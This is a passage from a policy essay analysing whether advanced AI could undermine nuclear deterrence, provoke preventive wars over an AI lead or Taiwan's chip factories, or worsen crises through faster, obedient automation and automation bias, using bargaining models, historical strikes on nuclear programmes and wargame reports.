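The tenfold estimate is uncertain. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two satellite launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only about two- to threefold. A tenfold fall would also require the cost of producing the rockets and services they sell to drop by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

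Pimpale replies that production costs and component prices both include a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over 100,000 dollars but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. This makes large savings plausible for specialised equipment made in small numbers. The argument is less convincing for 100,000 identical interceptors, because mass production already spreads the cost of design over many units. Pimpale also acknowledges that AI may be less useful for mass production, which depends on unwritten know-how.

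Pimpale's most ambitious proposal is to put the interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles soon after launch. Because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, he estimates that stopping ten missiles launched together from one place would take 100,000 interceptors. He assumes that each would weigh about a tonne and cost 100,000 dollars, and that the price of reaching orbit would fall from about 1,600 to 100 dollars per kilogram. The total would then be 20 billion dollars, half for the interceptors and half for launching them.

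The total cost depends heavily on these assumptions. With today's launch prices and interceptors that cost 1 million dollars each, close to past estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American plan of the 1980s, it would be 260 billion dollars. Much of the expected saving comes from reusable rockets, which don't require a lead in AI. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost around 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Although the two figures describe different systems, and Pimpale's covers building and launching the interceptors only once, the gap between them is very large.

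Even the 20-billion-dollar version wouldn't necessarily reverse the cost-exchange ratio. If it takes 100,000 interceptors to stop ten missiles launched together, an eleventh would require another 10,000, costing 2 billion dollars. The system would work much better against single missiles launched from scattered trucks, because the same interceptors could protect against launches in many places. Submarines are harder to counter because each can fire about one missile a minute from almost the same spot. Pimpale accepts that a rival might also group its submarines to overwhelm the defence.

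### How nearly perfect a strike would have to be

Suppose a state has 200 launchers with one warhead each. An attack destroys 95 per cent of them, so about 10 survive. Missile defences then stop 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, so on average about one arrives. Each launcher has a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving and getting its warhead through (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). If the failures are independent, the chance that no warhead arrives is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 63 per cent.

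To reduce that chance to 1 per cent with the same missile defences, the attacker would have to destroy about 99.95 per cent of the launchers, so small improvements in sensors are unlikely to be enough.

But the failures may not be independent. The launchers might all use the same radio or software, so one flaw might disable them all. Suppose the attacker finds such a flaw and has a 95 per cent chance of exploiting it. On average, 10 launchers still survive, but the actual number is either zero or 200. The missile defences could be all-or-nothing too, for example if one kind of decoy fooled every interceptor.

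| How the failures happen | Chance that at least one warhead arrives | Number that arrive if any do |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers and interceptors fail independently | 63% | Between one and two on average |
| One flaw disables all the launchers or none | 5% | About 20 |
| The launchers share a flaw, and the defences stop all warheads or none | 0.5% | 200 |

In each case, one warhead arrives on average. A shared weakness makes the attack much more likely to succeed completely, but far more disastrous if it fails. The attacker might also be wrong about the 95 per cent, because it can't test the flaw against the real launchers.

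AI may help an attacker most by finding weaknesses that a rival's weapons share, because it can search for software flaws without building anything the rival could see. A defender can use AI to look for the same flaws and can also keep different kinds of weapons. If silos, trucks and submarines each had a separate flaw that the attacker could exploit with a 95 per cent chance of success, all three attacks would succeed only about 86 per cent of the time, leaving about a 14 per cent chance that at least one whole force survived.

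### Where Pimpale and the sceptics disagree

Pimpale treats a disarming strike mainly as a huge engineering project that AI could make affordable, while Fearon treats it as an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test in advance. Cheaper hardware helps with only part of Fearon's problem. The attacker could test its interceptors more often against its own targets, but it still couldn't rehearse against the rival's real submarines and secret decoys. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even a president who believed the report might not be willing to risk the country's survival on it.

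Geist, in *Deterrence under uncertainty*, is also sceptical. Lin's (2025) review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, gives two of Geist's reasons. First, sensors can be faulty and enemies can plant false information, so analysts need a theory about which data to ignore, and they can't get that theory from the data alone. Second, data from many sensors are hard to combine, as the RAND analysts of future warfare also stressed. Extra data rule out some wrong answers, but they can increase the computing required faster than anyone can add computers.

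Lin notes that the argument about computing applies to the worst cases, and that ordinary cases may be much easier. But the rival has every reason to make its case as hard as possible. Pimpale might reply that missile defences could stop the few weapons the search missed, so his argument depends heavily on the cost of those defences.

The most important disagreement is probably about the length of the lead. Pimpale estimates that after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, an attacker would need two to five years to build what it needs, but he puts the current American lead over China at only seven months. A rival seven months behind would have equally good AI long before the attacker finished building. He expects leads to grow as governments guard their secrets and AI contributes more to its own development. If leads don't grow, the rival's missiles and decoys would become cheaper at almost the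 same time as the attacker's interceptors.

The sceptics also doubt that the rival would need equally good AI. Lin points out that a state knows its own weapons better than its enemy does and can test countermeasures in simulations. Many countermeasures, such as netting and decoys, are low-tech. Pimpale replies that the attacker's better AI would let it find ways around countermeasures faster than the rival could invent them. This is plausible if the attacker needs only new software, but much less so if it needs new satellites.

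Strategists also disagree about what losses an attacker would accept. Many academics think it makes little difference whether a first strike destroys 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, since the rest could still devastate the United States. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, and its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Winter-Levy regards this as a political question rather than a technical one. A government already at war might accept a risk it would never take in peacetime.

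More accurate weapons could also make leaders less reluctant to strike. Pimpale thinks that precise, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Even so, a leader would have to order the first large nuclear attack in history based on untested predictions. The sceptics have the stronger case if the rival has many varied weapons and is only months behind in AI, but their case weakens if the rival is several years behind and slow to notice the danger.

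### Large and small arsenals

The same technology could make a small arsenal vulnerable while leaving a large one secure. If the earlier success rates hold and failures are independent, the chance that at least one warhead gets through is about 10 per cent for a state with 20 launchers, 63 per cent for one with 200, and over 99 per cent for one with 1,000. North Korea would lose confidence in its deterrent long before Russia did. Fearon's observation that nuclear weapons protect North Korea from much richer states might stop being true, even if his argument still held for great powers.

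The number of warheads each launcher carries also matters. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If one with a full load escaped, defences that stopped 90 per cent of its warheads would still let 20 through. A few well-hidden submarines may therefore protect a state better than many truck-mounted launchers. But Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding submarines would threaten its whole deterrent.

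Attacking one nuclear-armed state might also bring in others, including some with larger arsenals. If China attacked the United States, it would have to consider Britain and France, which are committed to defend their NATO ally. If the United States disarmed China, Russia would still have its weapons and good reason to fear it was next.

### How a false belief in vulnerability could cause harm

A government that thinks its weapons are vulnerable may build more missiles, send its launchers and submarines out of their bases, or prepare to launch on warning, even if it is wrong. Its rival may see these steps as preparations for an attack and respond by building more weapons. The two could end up in an arms race even though neither could disarm the other.

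Some of these steps would make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy mentions driving trucks faster, having submarines communicate less and giving junior commanders authority to launch. Launching on warning keeps missiles in silos from being destroyed in a surprise attack, but it leaves leaders less time to discover that a warning is false. Pimpale accepts that a state could make its forces so quick to respond that accidental war became a bigger danger than a disarming strike. Other steps, such as using decoys and burying cables, protect the weapons without reducing the time leaders have to decide.

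Such fears can spread beyond the country a system is meant to counter, as China's reaction to THAAD, an American missile defence system in South Korea, shows. The United States had an obvious reason to protect South Korea from North Korean missiles, but China still protested strongly because it feared the system could help distinguish its real warheads from decoys. A satellite network for tracking trucks or ships could cause similar alarm.

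These fears may be worst while the technology is immature. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes early "hype periods" in which people think a technology works better than it does. It also argues that states less confident in their second-strike forces are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A leader who wrongly believes a disarming strike would work may also take greater risks in a crisis.

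### The nuclear situation in 2026

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House blames this partly on the war in Ukraine and partly on American concern that China's nuclear build-up had left the US arsenal too small. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China all want to upgrade their arsenals to fill what they see as gaps in deterrence. He says the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the treaty expired.

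Other countries can't be sure why China is expanding its forces. In July 2026 it carried out its third missile test in the Pacific, after tests in the 1980s and 2024. One plausible motive is fear of an American first strike. Pimpale says this fear was reportedly among the reasons China moved towards launching on warning. More launchers would help protect against such a strike. In the earlier example, increasing the number from 200 to 400 raises the chance that at least one warhead gets through from 63 to about 87 per cent. But the build-up also gives the United States a reason to want more weapons and better defences.

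In January 2025, President Trump announced a much larger American missile defence programme, now called Golden Dome. Pimpale describes it as a step towards the large orbital defence he has in mind. Golden Dome may never be able to stop a full Russian or Chinese attack, but Chinese planners have to prepare for the system the United States might have in ten years, and they can't assume it will fail.

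Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power that armed forces use for research. He doubts that a state with a clear lead would accept one, because only its rival would benefit. But he thinks the lead in AI could still pass from the United States to China. Limits might therefore be easier to negotiate now, while neither government knows which would have to give up more.

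## Whether states would attack to stop or protect a lead in AI

Any treaty limiting AI would have to hold even after one side became strong enough to break it. A government that doubts the treaty would hold may prefer to fight earlier, while its chances are better. Theorists of war have studied this motive for decades, mostly in relation to armies and nuclear weapons. Their models give some idea of how large and fast an AI-driven shift in power would have to be to cause a war.

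### Why a declining state might fight

James Fearon's article *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle that wars happen even though they harm both sides, so there should usually be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute a prize worth 10, and a war would do each of them harm worth 2. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 from a war. Both would therefore be better off with any division of the prize that gives each of them more than 3.

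Fearon gives two main reasons why states might fight anyway. Governments bluff about their strength and determination, so each misjudges what the other would accept. They may also be unable to commit to a settlement. Robert Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that this inability to commit explains more wars than scholars had recognised. If power shifts far and fast enough, two governments may fight even if they know everything about each other.

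Suppose, for example, that the prize yields 1 a year forever, and each government values next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's. The prize is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. One state is about to fall behind, so its chance of winning a war will drop from 50 per cent this year to 20 per cent next year.

Fighting now is worth 3 to the declining state. Fighting next year would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0, so a rival that could dictate terms then would not have to leave the declining state anything. The most the rival can offer for peace is this year's entire yield of 1, so the declining state attacks because fighting now is worth more.

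Both states would do better if the rising state promised to keep sharing the disputed benefits, and it might make that promise sincerely. But once it is stronger, it will have no reason to keep sharing them, and nobody will be able to force it to.

The example may be too harsh in assuming that the stronger state takes all it can get. The rising state would also lose 2 by fighting a war next year, so it would expect 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 from fighting and should accept any deal that left its rival no more than 4. If the two settled halfway between 0 and 4, the declining state would get 2 from next year onwards, and peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to it. It would still narrowly prefer to attack.

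The cost of war makes a much bigger difference. If war cost the declining state 6, fighting now would be worth −1, so the state would stay at peace. When the rival can dictate terms, any cost above 4 would prevent the attack. A nuclear war would probably cost more than almost any prize is worth, which is the main reason to expect restraint between the United States and China. However, a government that expected its rival to destroy or subjugate it would value the prize much more.

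### Slow shifts and uncertain ones

The speed of the decline matters as well as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls by the same 30 percentage points, but over four years. War next year is then worth 2.25 to it, and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.25, or about 3.03. That is slightly more than the 3 it expects from fighting now, so the rival can concede enough to prevent an attack this year and in each later year. If the fall takes three years, peace is worth at most 2.8 and the state attacks.

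Work on slow adoption by Ding and by Narayanan and Kapoor therefore matters for the risk of war as well as the balance of power. If AI takes decades to change armies and economies, a declining state may never reach a point where fighting is better than waiting.

The state may also be unsure whether the shift will happen at all. If it doesn't, the state can still secure 3 next year. If the probability of the shift is q, peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − q), or 3.7 − 2.7q, which is less than 3 only if q is above about 26 per cent. At least when the losses from war are as small as in this example, leaders should wait if they think there is a one in ten chance that a rival's AI project will transform the balance of power, and attack if they think the chance is one in two.

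A shift must therefore be both fast and visible in advance to provoke an attack. Delaney notes that a large breakthrough in algorithms might take China by surprise, though he thinks such a breakthrough would be unexpected after years of fairly steady progress. China would have no reason to attack over a breakthrough it didn't know about. Steady progress would give it plenty of warning, but the balance might never change enough in a single year to justify a war.

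### Why reliable control doesn't remove the motive

Reliable control makes an AI obey its operator, but it doesn't limit what the operator can order. A declining state fears what a rising state will order its AI to do in the future, and a reliably controlled AI would carry out those orders too. The rising state's government would therefore have to promise not to exploit its advantage, and such promises are hard to make credible.

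Reliable control of advanced AI could lead a rival to attack. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that an American project will produce AI capable of overturning the balance of power, but only a 50 per cent chance that such an AI would work reliably in a war. They would then put the chance of a real shift in power at 20 per cent, which we can assume is too low to justify an attack. If engineers made the AI reliable, the chance would rise to 40 per cent, which we can assume is high enough. But China would also have one less reason to attack, because it would no longer have to fear that the American AI would escape control.

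### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this reasoning to AI most clearly, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether AGI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

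Their framework has four variables, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in his newsletter (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). The first three are the nature of the expected shift in power, how well each way of attacking would work, and what the attacker would lose by using it. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either because the rival will attack or because it will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

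Three of these appear in the worked example as the falling chance of victory, the cost of war and the assumption that a stronger rival takes everything. It leaves out effectiveness because war in the example settles the dispute for good. An attack on data centres, however, might delay the rival by only a year. The attacker would then bear much of the cost of war and soon face the same decision again.

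Burdette and Demelash apply the framework to three scenarios in which the pressure to act might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The risk is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets these first will keep them.

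A state that already has AGI would have better weapons to attack with and would no longer have to guess whether AGI was possible. This may explain the ranking, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. In a scenario from a commentary by LawAI, a research institute that studies law and AI, the only country with AGI puts the equivalent of a nation of geniuses to work on new weapons. It might then be tempted to launch a war of conquest before its rivals caught up.

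The bargaining model also supports the ranking. The table compares a state that expects to fall behind with one that has a monopoly and expects to lose it. Each state's chance of victory will fall by 30 percentage points within a year.

| | Expects to fall behind | Expects to lose its monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war this year | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of winning a war next year | 20% | 50% |
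| Attacks if war costs less than this, when the rising state will dictate terms | 4 | 7 |
| Attacks if war costs each side less than this, when the two will split the gains from peace evenly | About 2.1 | 2.5 |

The state with the monopoly is willing to accept greater losses in a war in both cases, because it is more likely to win. The difference is large only if it expects a rival that has caught up to dictate terms, which seems unlikely when the two are equals. The model's result therefore points in the same direction as Burdette and Demelash's argument, but the effect may be small.

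Burdette and Demelash's ranking makes Aschenbrenner's advice look more dangerous, because it raises the question of what the United States would do later, when China was about to catch up. Critics have mostly asked whether China would attack while the United States pulled ahead.

### How low the probability is

Hendrycks and colleagues expect much more conflict. They predict that states will act to disable AI projects that threaten them. Mazarr quotes this prediction but rejects their remedy. Much of what they predict is sabotage that would fall short of war, which explains some of the disagreement.

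But sabotage could lead to war. Delaney's guesses, described earlier, imply about a 17 per cent chance that China seriously delays American AI through sabotage and the United States doesn't back down. Such a confrontation might stop well short of nuclear war, but given this figure, it's hard to see how the probability of war could be low unless the two governments are good at managing escalation.

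Rendall and colleagues are closer to Burdette and Demelash. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They would think war much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. This qualification is sensible, but outsiders would find an intelligence explosion hard to detect.

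Even a low probability of war could be too high. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* supposes that AI is as likely to reduce the yearly risk of nuclear war tenfold as to increase it tenfold. The average of these two outcomes is about five times the present risk, or about 0.5 per cent a year if the risk today were 0.1 per cent.

### What leaders believe

The probabilities in the bargaining model are leaders' own estimates. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller distinguishes what AI can do from what decision-makers think it can do. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state could feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

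Clark concludes that if the risk of attack rises with leaders' belief in powerful AI, advisers who explain to them how powerful AI might become could make war more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant would be a poor solution, since they might then discover the truth during a crisis, with no plan for dealing with it. Advisers could instead be careful to explain how uncertain the military benefits are. In the worked example, lowering a leader's estimate from 40 to 20 per cent is enough to prevent the war.

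Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals have or want. She argues that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because a long period of ambiguity leaves more time for miscalculation. In the bargaining model, however, a faster shift in power is more dangerous, because states go to war if the shift takes one year but not if it takes four.

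Both arguments could be right, since they describe different causes of war. Kreps worries that governments will misjudge each other, while governments in the model fight with perfect information. Faster progress would shorten the period of confusion but make the shift in power more abrupt. Transparency is the easier part of her proposal to accept. A government has less reason to attack a rival if it can see that the rival's AI is unimpressive, though it has more reason if it sees that the AI is impressive.

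Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups. A state can protect its AI so that an attack seems unlikely to work, threaten retaliation, or reward a rival for leaving it alone, for example by sharing technology. Threatening retaliation is the weakest of the three against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, because the victim may not know who was responsible. Burdette and Demelash favour protection and, like Mazarr, recommend dispersing data centres.

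The model also gives some support for offering rewards. If the declining state in the example could count on getting more than about 2.2 from next year onwards, it wouldn't attack. A treaty promising this would have the usual commitment problem. The leader could avoid that problem by handing over something it can't take back, such as the technology itself, but it would have to give up part of its lead.

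### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced this decision before, when a rival was about to build nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the nuclear test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help stop China's nuclear programme or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage.

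Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb the following month. In 1969, after fighting with China on their border, the Soviet Union considered an attack and sounded out American officials about it. It did not attack.

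The United States also chose not to go to war to keep its nuclear monopoly, although a few American officers and intellectuals wanted to use the bomb, or threaten to, before the Soviet Union had one. This counts against the claim that monopolists are the most likely attackers. One explanation is that the monopoly gave the United States less of an advantage than the word suggests. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. American intelligence also expected the Soviet Union to take several years longer to build a bomb than it did, so attacking did not seem urgent.

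Israel, by contrast, has repeatedly attacked its rivals' nuclear sites. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. It destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, when the United States also struck three sites, including the enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Most experts believe Israel is the only country in the region with nuclear weapons, so each of these attacks was meant to preserve a regional monopoly, which fits Burdette and Demelash's ranking well.

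These attacks had mixed results. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had been drifting before 1981, and that the attack on Osirak led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret one. That programme was unfinished when the 1991 Gulf War exposed it to inspectors. Syria didn't retaliate for the 2007 attack on its reactor and apparently never rebuilt it.

A leaked early American assessment found that the 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later claimed up to two years. International inspectors lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A much larger American war against Iran followed, which suggests that the strikes had resolved little.

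Governments also act on false alarms. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States extensively debated pre-emptive and preventive attack (RAND, 2006). In 2003 it invaded Iraq, largely over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, even though inspectors had been in the country until days before the invasion. A government trying to judge the software in a rival's data centres would usually have less evidence.

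Statistical studies are a useful check on individual cases, which are easy to select to suit an argument. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to do so if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies.

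By these measures, the United States would be more likely to attack China's AI than one might guess from their economic ties. The two armies fought each other in Korea, China is an autocracy, and their foreign policies often conflict. But the study examined targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show how strongly a nuclear arsenal discourages an attack. It also counted attacks that governments only considered, and governments can consider an attack without carrying it out, as the United States did with China.

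### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference from Israel's strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran is that the two leading countries in AI already have nuclear weapons. Israel could bomb those countries without risking nuclear retaliation, but an American president who bombed Chinese data centres, or a Chinese leader who bombed American ones, would risk it. The closest precedent for two nuclear-armed states is the Soviet Union's decision in 1969 not to attack China's small nuclear arsenal.

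A nuclear programme is a better target than an AI project. It depends on a handful of reactors and enrichment plants that have few peaceful uses, whereas destroying data centres would also hurt customers with no connection to a military project. The effects of a nuclear weapon are also well known, while a government that attacked an AI project would be acting on a prediction of what the project might produce.

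All of this makes an attack on AI less likely than an attack on a nuclear programme, but one difference raises the risk. A first nuclear weapon mostly gives a state security against invasion, as it did for North Korea, and its neighbours can tolerate that. If the dominance view is correct, the first superintelligence would let a state disarm its neighbours. American officials accepted a Chinese bomb partly because they expected it to change little, and they might not have accepted one that threatened to make their own arsenal useless.

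History before 1945 is less reassuring about how great powers behave when they expect to be left helpless. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Some historians count Germany's decision for war in 1914 as an example, because German generals expected Russia's rearmament to leave them outmatched by about 1917. Others blame alliances, miscalculation or domestic politics. The case is more relevant to AI than Osirak in that both sides were great powers, but its relevance is limited because neither could destroy the other's cities within hours, as nuclear powers can now.

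### What strategic games suggest

No state has yet had to decide whether to attack to stop or protect a lead in AI, so researchers ask people to act out the decision. One of the best-known exercises is Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes four teams playing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game usually takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, and his colleagues also made an online version but found in-person games more instructive.

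*Beyond human control* (2025) describes a game played in Paris by 12 people, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, with the game set in 2026, the American team tried to hold back Chinese AI by blocking all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

The example is some evidence of how experienced people behave under competitive pressure, since the American team quickly turned to a drastic measure. It is much weaker evidence about China, because the higher risk of invasion was the moderator's judgement and the Chinese team hadn't chosen to invade. A moderator with a different view of Chinese politics might have announced a lower risk.

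Many games are more informative than one. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising over four years. They describe races that destabilised relations between the players, and international agreements that often emerged but were hard to keep robust. The researchers helped to design or run the game, and its rules assume a view of how AI develops. The patterns they found are good hypotheses about real governments, but we can't use them to estimate how often those governments would go to war.

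RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants recommend how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's traditional procedures. How much time participants thought they had also depended on what they took "AGI" to mean.

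This agrees with the bargaining model and with Burdette and Demelash, who also link the danger to a belief that moving first brings a lasting advantage. It also reveals a danger that the model leaves out, which is that a frightened government would skip procedures through which it might learn that the alarm was false. However, the aggressive responses that participants recommended weren't necessarily attacks, and participants might be more cautious with real lives at stake than in an afternoon's exercise.

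Games are probably better at showing the risk of sabotage than at predicting war. Players regularly sabotaged each other in the exercises that MIRI's David Abecassis described, and the simplest version of Root's mathematical model also ends in sabotage. Players have no real cities to lose, so they may take risks that real leaders wouldn't, but they may also avoid nuclear war simply because it would end the game.

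### Taiwan's chip factories

A war over AI might start in Taiwan, without either great power attacking the other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from the island, which China claims as its territory. They think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. China's claim is much older than the AI race, so AI would add a motive to a dispute that could cause a war anyway.

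Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would be the least convincing motive for an attack, although it is the obvious one. Taiwan's chip makers rely on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of skilled engineers. An invading army might take the factories undamaged and still be unable to make chips. Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate.

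China might instead want to deny the chips to the United States. In the bargaining model, restricting the supply of computing power would slow the shift in power. A blockade would do this without an attack on American soil, so Chinese leaders might consider it less likely to lead to nuclear war than bombing data centres in Virginia.

Denying the United States new chips would work slowly at first, because the country would keep the chips it already had. The larger effect would be to slow the growth of its computing power. If that computing power would otherwise have doubled every year, two years without new chips would leave the United States with a quarter of what it would have had. China would also lose any chips it was getting from Taiwan, but its own factories could keep producing less advanced ones.

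Export controls affect how much China would lose by attacking Taiwan. If China can buy chips made there, it would lose them in a war. If the United States cuts it off completely, China has much less to lose from shutting the factories down. This is probably the best justification for the moderator's ruling in Paris. Trump's critics tend to overlook that it is also an argument for selling China some chips, although those chips would help China catch up. The effect is unlikely to be decisive, because China would lose far more than access to chips in a war over Taiwan.

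Some strategists, including Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in *Broken Nest* (2021), have suggested protecting Taiwan by threatening to wreck its chip factories if China invades. The threat might deter a government that wanted the chips for itself. But if China's aim were to stop the United States from getting them, wrecking the factories would achieve that aim.

Moving chip production out of Taiwan also has mixed effects. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona. As American production grows, an attack on Taiwan would do less damage to American AI, so China has less reason to attack for that purpose. But the change takes years, and China might attack before it loses the chance to cut off the supply. The United States might also become less willing to fight for Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's chips, and Chinese leaders who expected this would see less risk in invading for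 older reasons unrelated to AI.

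## Whether faithful automation makes crises more dangerous

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, and he was right. Michael Horowitz retells the story in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* to illustrate the danger of trusting machines. The story also suggests that obedience alone doesn't make machines safe. An automated officer with orders to pass on every alarm would have obeyed them by passing on this false one.

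An AI that follows orders exactly can still misjudge what is happening, and its operator does not control the rival's AI. Such an AI can therefore make a crisis worse by leaving people less time to decide, by entering a cycle of reactions with a rival's system, or by giving advice that leaders trust too readily.

### Less time to decide

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act faster than their opponents. Horowitz argues that if AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it has time to think. It may then plan to launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to fire them. Time pressure also makes people rely more on intuition and less on deliberate reasoning.

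AI's effect on a crisis depends on what it speeds up. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 12 minutes to confirm the launch, which leaves a president 18 minutes to respond. If AI confirms the launch in two minutes, the president has 28. But if AI also helps the enemy cut the president's communications ten minutes after the launch, the president has only eight.

Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if the person has time to check it. At the reported rate of 5,000 targets a day in the war against Iran, twenty officers working eight-hour days would have less than two minutes to check each target.

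### Sound instructions that interact badly

In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook about flies to more than 23 million dollars, though neither program malfunctioned. One always charged slightly less than its competitor, while the other always charged about 27 per cent more.

Two navies could do something similar. Suppose each has 20 ships ready near a disputed island and tells its AI to keep 10 per cent more ready than the rival. Each order is sensible on its own, but both can't be met. After ten adjustments, one navy will have about 52 ships ready. If officers make one adjustment a day, this takes ten days and somebody will probably notice the pattern, but AI systems making one an hour would get there overnight.

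*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) calls such results emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed but which arises when fairly simple parts interact. Shanahan, a retired American general, worries mostly about errors spreading between one country's systems. The problem is harder between rivals, because neither can test its system against the other's before a crisis.

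Unlike the booksellers' programs, a more capable AI would foresee the spiral. But it would stop escalating only if its operator cared more about calm than about having more ships. If each operator expected the other to back down first, both systems might keep escalating despite foreseeing the result.

### Advice that leaders trust too readily

Psychologists call excessive trust in machines automation bias. In an experiment that Horowitz cites, Linda Skitka and her colleagues gave some volunteers a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Volunteers without the aid did better. Those who had it missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when other indicators, which were always correct, contradicted it. American Patriot missile crews made a similar mistake in 2003, when they fired on friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified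 them.

Nuclear warning is an especially hard task for AI. Developers have no large collection of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they have to use simulations. Users also get few chances to learn when the AI is wrong.

Shanahan adds that leaders may not know AI has shaped the advice they receive. Suppose two agencies warn of an attack, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. If both agencies relied on the same model, that chance could be as high as 10 per cent, but a president who didn't know this would still think that one agency had confirmed the other's warning.

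Reliable control might even increase overreliance. Leaders would probably come to trust an AI that had never disobeyed them, although obedience is no evidence that its estimates are right.

### A crisis in which every system obeys

Suppose American and Chinese ships are following each other near Taiwan, and neither government wants a war.

1. An American sea drone's rudder jams, and the drone hits a Chinese frigate.
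2. A Chinese AI has orders to protect the fleet from further drones. It jams radio signals in the area, as its admirals have authorised it to do.
3. The jamming also interrupts an American missile-warning link. An American AI has orders to protect bombers whenever warning is lost, so it tells their crews to take off.
4. A Chinese AI estimates the chance of an American attack. It knows about the collision and the bombers but not about the lost link, and reasonably puts the chance at 40 per cent.
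5. Chinese leaders think they have ten minutes. Two agencies give them the same estimate, because both use the same AI. The leaders order mobile nuclear missiles out of their garrisons, and American satellites see them leave.

Each government now sees the other preparing for nuclear war. Every system has followed its orders, and people made the most dangerous decision themselves. A telephone call about the bombers might have prevented that decision. The United States could also have required an officer to confirm the order to take off, but in a real attack it might have lost the bombers because of the delay.

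### How the same machines could calm a crisis

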